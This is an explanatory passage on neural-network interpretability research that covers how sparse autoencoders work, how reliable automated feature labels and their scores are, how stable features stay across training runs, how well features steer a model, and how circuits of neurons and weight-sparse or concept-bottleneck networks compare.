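If a network stores its concepts in directions that involve many neurons, a better explainer or a bigger budget won't help much, because the neuron is the wrong unit to label. Researchers have tested this idea by rewriting the activations of trained networks in terms of new units, and by training networks in ways that should make their own units easier to interpret.

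### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations x of one layer and turns them into a much longer list z, with one number per SAE feature. It then tries to rebuild x from z. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

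Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant offset b_dec. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the average loss. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W_dec usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the activity penalty just by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

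In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, feature A's direction is at 60°, so it activates the neurons at 0.5 and 0.87. An SAE with one unit per feature can reconstruct these activations with a single unit at 1, for a penalty of λ. An SAE whose units follow the two neurons needs one unit at 0.5 and the other at 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the SAE with one unit per feature because its penalty is lower.

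The SAE's loss doesn't refer to human concepts, though, so SAE features will match concepts only if the network's own features do and the SAE finds those features.

### Scores for neurons and features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), Anthropic researchers compared neurons with SAE features in their language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Another of their models, Claude 3 Opus, labelled 100 random neurons and 100 random features, then used the labels to predict activations on held-out text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features on average. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

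This is fairly good evidence that SAE features are easier to label than neurons. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because a label can score well and still fail on new text, as Huang and colleagues found for neurons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight SAE features that never responded to new passages written to fit their labels, even though the labels scored above 0.9. For three of them, a flaw in the test may explain this, because the passages began with the text that was supposed to activate the feature. The study also found features with scores of 0.6 or less that responded reliably to such passages and looked interpretable.

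### Defects of the feature and defects of the label

A low score could mean that a feature has no clear concept or that the explainer missed it. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases for all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9b, a Google language model. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each labelled every feature. Each label then received a detection score and a fuzzing score, both from Llama, and an embedding score.

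Three experts used this information and 20 activating excerpts per feature to sort the features into five categories, two of which are for defects of the feature. In noisy activation, the excerpts have no coherent pattern. In incoherent splitting, two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but seemed to leave out "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked fine when viewed alone.

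Two other categories cover flawed labels. A feature falls under "missed syntax" if the explainers overlooked a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, and under "missed context" if they overlooked a shared topic or tone. The remaining features count as well explained.

| Category | What is at fault | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
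| Noisy activation | Feature | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Incoherent splitting | Feature | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Missed syntax | Label | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | Label | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

By these estimates, nearly half of the features have no coherent pattern, and bad features are at least five times as common as bad labels. The estimates are much less certain than the agreement between the experts suggests, because each expert gave a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 features, in about two hours of labelling. Classifiers trained on the experts' judgments sorted the other 99%.

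Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had categorised with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Averaged over the five categories, the experts' judgments had an F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' had a score of 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were harder than average, so the classifiers may have done better on the rest.

The even split between good and bad features may also come partly from the software, which automatically rejects the labels of features whose average score is below a threshold. The default threshold roughly balances the two groups. The experts could change it, but if they kept it near the default, it would have contributed a lot to the even split.

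"Noisy activation" is also a broad category. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features, and features best described by their effect on the output, might need their own categories. Features with a pattern that people have no word for would probably be labeled noisy too. So the 45% is better read as the share of features in which an expert would find no pattern, though some of them may have one.

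The study found a weakness in automatic scores. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by score alone, they misclassified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained.

### Good scores from random networks

An SAE is supposed to reveal what a network has learned, so it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that a repeated word no longer gave the model the same input.

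Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

A simple calculation helps explain why random networks can do so well. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and only a few entries of z are active. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the feature directions but leaves the same few entries of z active, so an SAE can still find the features. The ReLU complicates this, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks with a ReLU also preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

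In a random language model, the entries of z that survive are mostly words. The same word always enters the network as the same numbers, so some features will respond to that word alone. A label such as "the word 'apple'" is then easy to write and scores well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in the trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

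So the labels of random networks may be correct, but they describe the text and don't show what training added. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average score can't show whether SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with such restrictions reached an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also close on other standard tests, such as finding a given concept with a few features (0.69 against 0.72).

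The restriction still leaves room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature at right angles to that start. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, could also learn freely. The researchers therefore tested stricter versions. In one, the feature directions couldn't change at all, and in another, the encoder's weights stayed random and training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. Interpretability scores stayed fairly high, which is harder to attribute to training.

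### Whether SAEs find the right features

To check directly whether an SAE finds a network's features, researchers need activations whose features they know. Korznikov and colleagues made such activations by adding up random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They used 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE as many units as there were directions.

When all the directions were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. TopK replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions; BatchTopK, for example, found three.

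The researchers then made some directions much rarer than others, as they seem to be in real language models. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. An SAE may therefore have no unit for a rare concept even if the network represents it.

With real networks, we can run a weaker test by checking whether different SAEs find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods chose the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7. The shares for Gemma-2-2B were as follows:

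| Training tokens | Shared features, ReLU design | Shared features, BatchTopK design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Without the similarity requirement, more than 80% of the features had a consistent partner at 50 million tokens. But partners can have quite different meanings. In one moderately similar pair, the smaller run's feature was labeled as cancer and other medical topics, and its partner as mathematical expressions and code.

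SAEs trained on less data often had higher interpretability scores than those trained on more. A good average score is therefore not evidence that another training run would find the same features.

It is hard to say how bad 29% is, because two SAEs both trained on 500 million tokens might also disagree on many features. The comparison may even be too favourable, because the two runs may have started from the same random weights. The evidence that suggests this is that in two of three example pairs, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting weights learn substantially different features.

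They also cite evidence that makes the instability less worrying. The unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and, as groups, cover similar directions in each run. Different runs may therefore be dividing the same information in different ways. That would support the idea that the directions are real, but it would also mean that labels for one run's features describe only one of the possible divisions.

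### Whether clear features are useful

Researchers often use SAE features for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while it generates text. If the feature's label is "cake", the model should start writing about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each SAE an interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, a language model rated whether the concept appeared in the text, whether the text still followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent.

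The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two random SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time. The association was strongest for the SAEs with the fewest active features and disappeared for those with the most.

Wang and colleagues then tried to select the features that steer best, by measuring how much amplifying each feature changes the model's confidence about the next token. This method improved steering scores by about 53% over the best existing selection criterion. Among the selected features, the association between steering scores and interpretability was close to zero.

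Those figures compare whole SAEs. Kulkarni and colleagues compared single features in their SAE for CLIP's image network, using CLIP-Dissect's similarity score to measure interpretability. To measure steering, they passed a blank white image through the network, set one feature to a fixed value and prompted LLaVA, a model that takes CLIP's output as input, to describe the image in one word. They then compared that word with the feature's label.

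Of the 65,536 features, 39% were above average in interpretability, 44% in steering and 18.8% in both. If the two properties were unrelated, we would expect 17% to be above average in both, so interpretability is a very weak predictor of steering. This is surprising, because a wrong label should lower both scores, which alone would create some association.

A feature that reliably detects a concept could help someone monitor a model even if amplifying the feature does not steer the model usefully.

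### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons do much better when researchers ask which units produce a particular answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a set of units that is enough to perform a task, in this case choosing the verb that agrees with a subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". If m is the model's preference for the right verb, then

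faithfulness = (m with only the circuit running − m with nothing running) ÷ (m of the full model − m with nothing running)

Units that aren't running stay fixed at their average activation. Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 5 points, the circuit alone prefers it by 4.8, and the preference is 1 point when every unit is fixed. The faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's units and letting the rest run. If the circuit is complete, the preference should fall to about 1 point, the same as with every unit fixed.

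About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE features, partly because they used the neurons' activations after a matrix in each transformer layer had mixed them. Nothing encourages features to align with the mixed numbers. Using the activations from before the mixing made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

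Neurons also have the advantage of reproducing the model exactly. An SAE's reconstruction always leaves an error, and part of the model's answer may depend on what the SAE left out.

Even when a task needs only a few neurons, some of them may match no clear concept. Arora and colleagues examined this by asking the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and looked up their descriptions in Choi and colleagues' database. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the groups, multiplying the neurons' activations by a suitable factor changed the model's answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state.

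One neuron, whose description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had an even clearer effect. Changing its activation alone switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where changing a single neuron had the expected effect, so their negative result doesn't hold for every model and every kind of intervention.

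But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Some descriptions also fit only loosely. For example, a neuron in the "say Austin" group had a description about words ending in "un". The study is good evidence against discarding neurons as units of analysis, but it doesn't show that most neurons match a concept.

### Networks trained to be readable

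Researchers can also train a network whose neurons are less likely to mix concepts, rather than look for better units in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by removing most of the connections, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

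The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers reduced each model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. At the same level of task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early layer is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another in the same layer is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The full circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

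Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and mislead the model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a high label score.

These are favourable cases, though, because the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple. Working out the circuits took about a day per task. Some of the units had the same meaning across all the training data, but others didn't.

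For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They say sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two, hoping to use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. The results are preliminary.

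A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), labels single weights instead of neurons. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) restricts the neurons instead of the weights, by letting only the most active ones pass on a signal. GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 random neurons and used each label to sort 20 held-out excerpts, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6% correctly. That score was 43% higher than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which must have scored about 61%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers also inspected 20 of the restricted neurons by hand and found a specific concept for every one, such as verbs of planning or the moral at the end of a story. The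 two models predicted text equally well, so a difference in ability can't explain the result, but they may have differed in size or in the compute they needed.

### Concepts assigned in advance

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search for labels. Its designers choose a list of concepts and train one unit to predict each concept. The rest of the network computes the answer from these predictions alone. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate whether the bird has features such as a hooked beak or a red wing, then use those estimates to predict the species.

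The network can't use anything that isn't on the list. If two species have the same values for every listed concept, the classifier can't tell them apart, however different they look. A longer list helps, but someone has to supply training examples for each new concept or rely on a model such as CLIP to recognise it. As Kulkarni and colleagues point out, a network limited to a list also can't discover a concept its designers didn't think of, whereas an SAE can.

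A unit trained to detect a named concept may learn to detect something else. If most of the birds with hooked beaks in the training data sit on bare branches, the "hooked beak" unit could learn to respond to branches. It therefore needs the same tests on new images as any other labelled neuron.

Kulkarni and colleagues replaced an SAE's weakest features with units for chosen concepts, aiming to keep the advantages of both methods. This raised interpretability by 32% and steering by 14.5% on average. Part of the gain must come from removing the features that scored lowest on those same measures. But removing them also made the SAE reconstruct the network's activations less accurately, and the new units had to be trained to make up for the loss.
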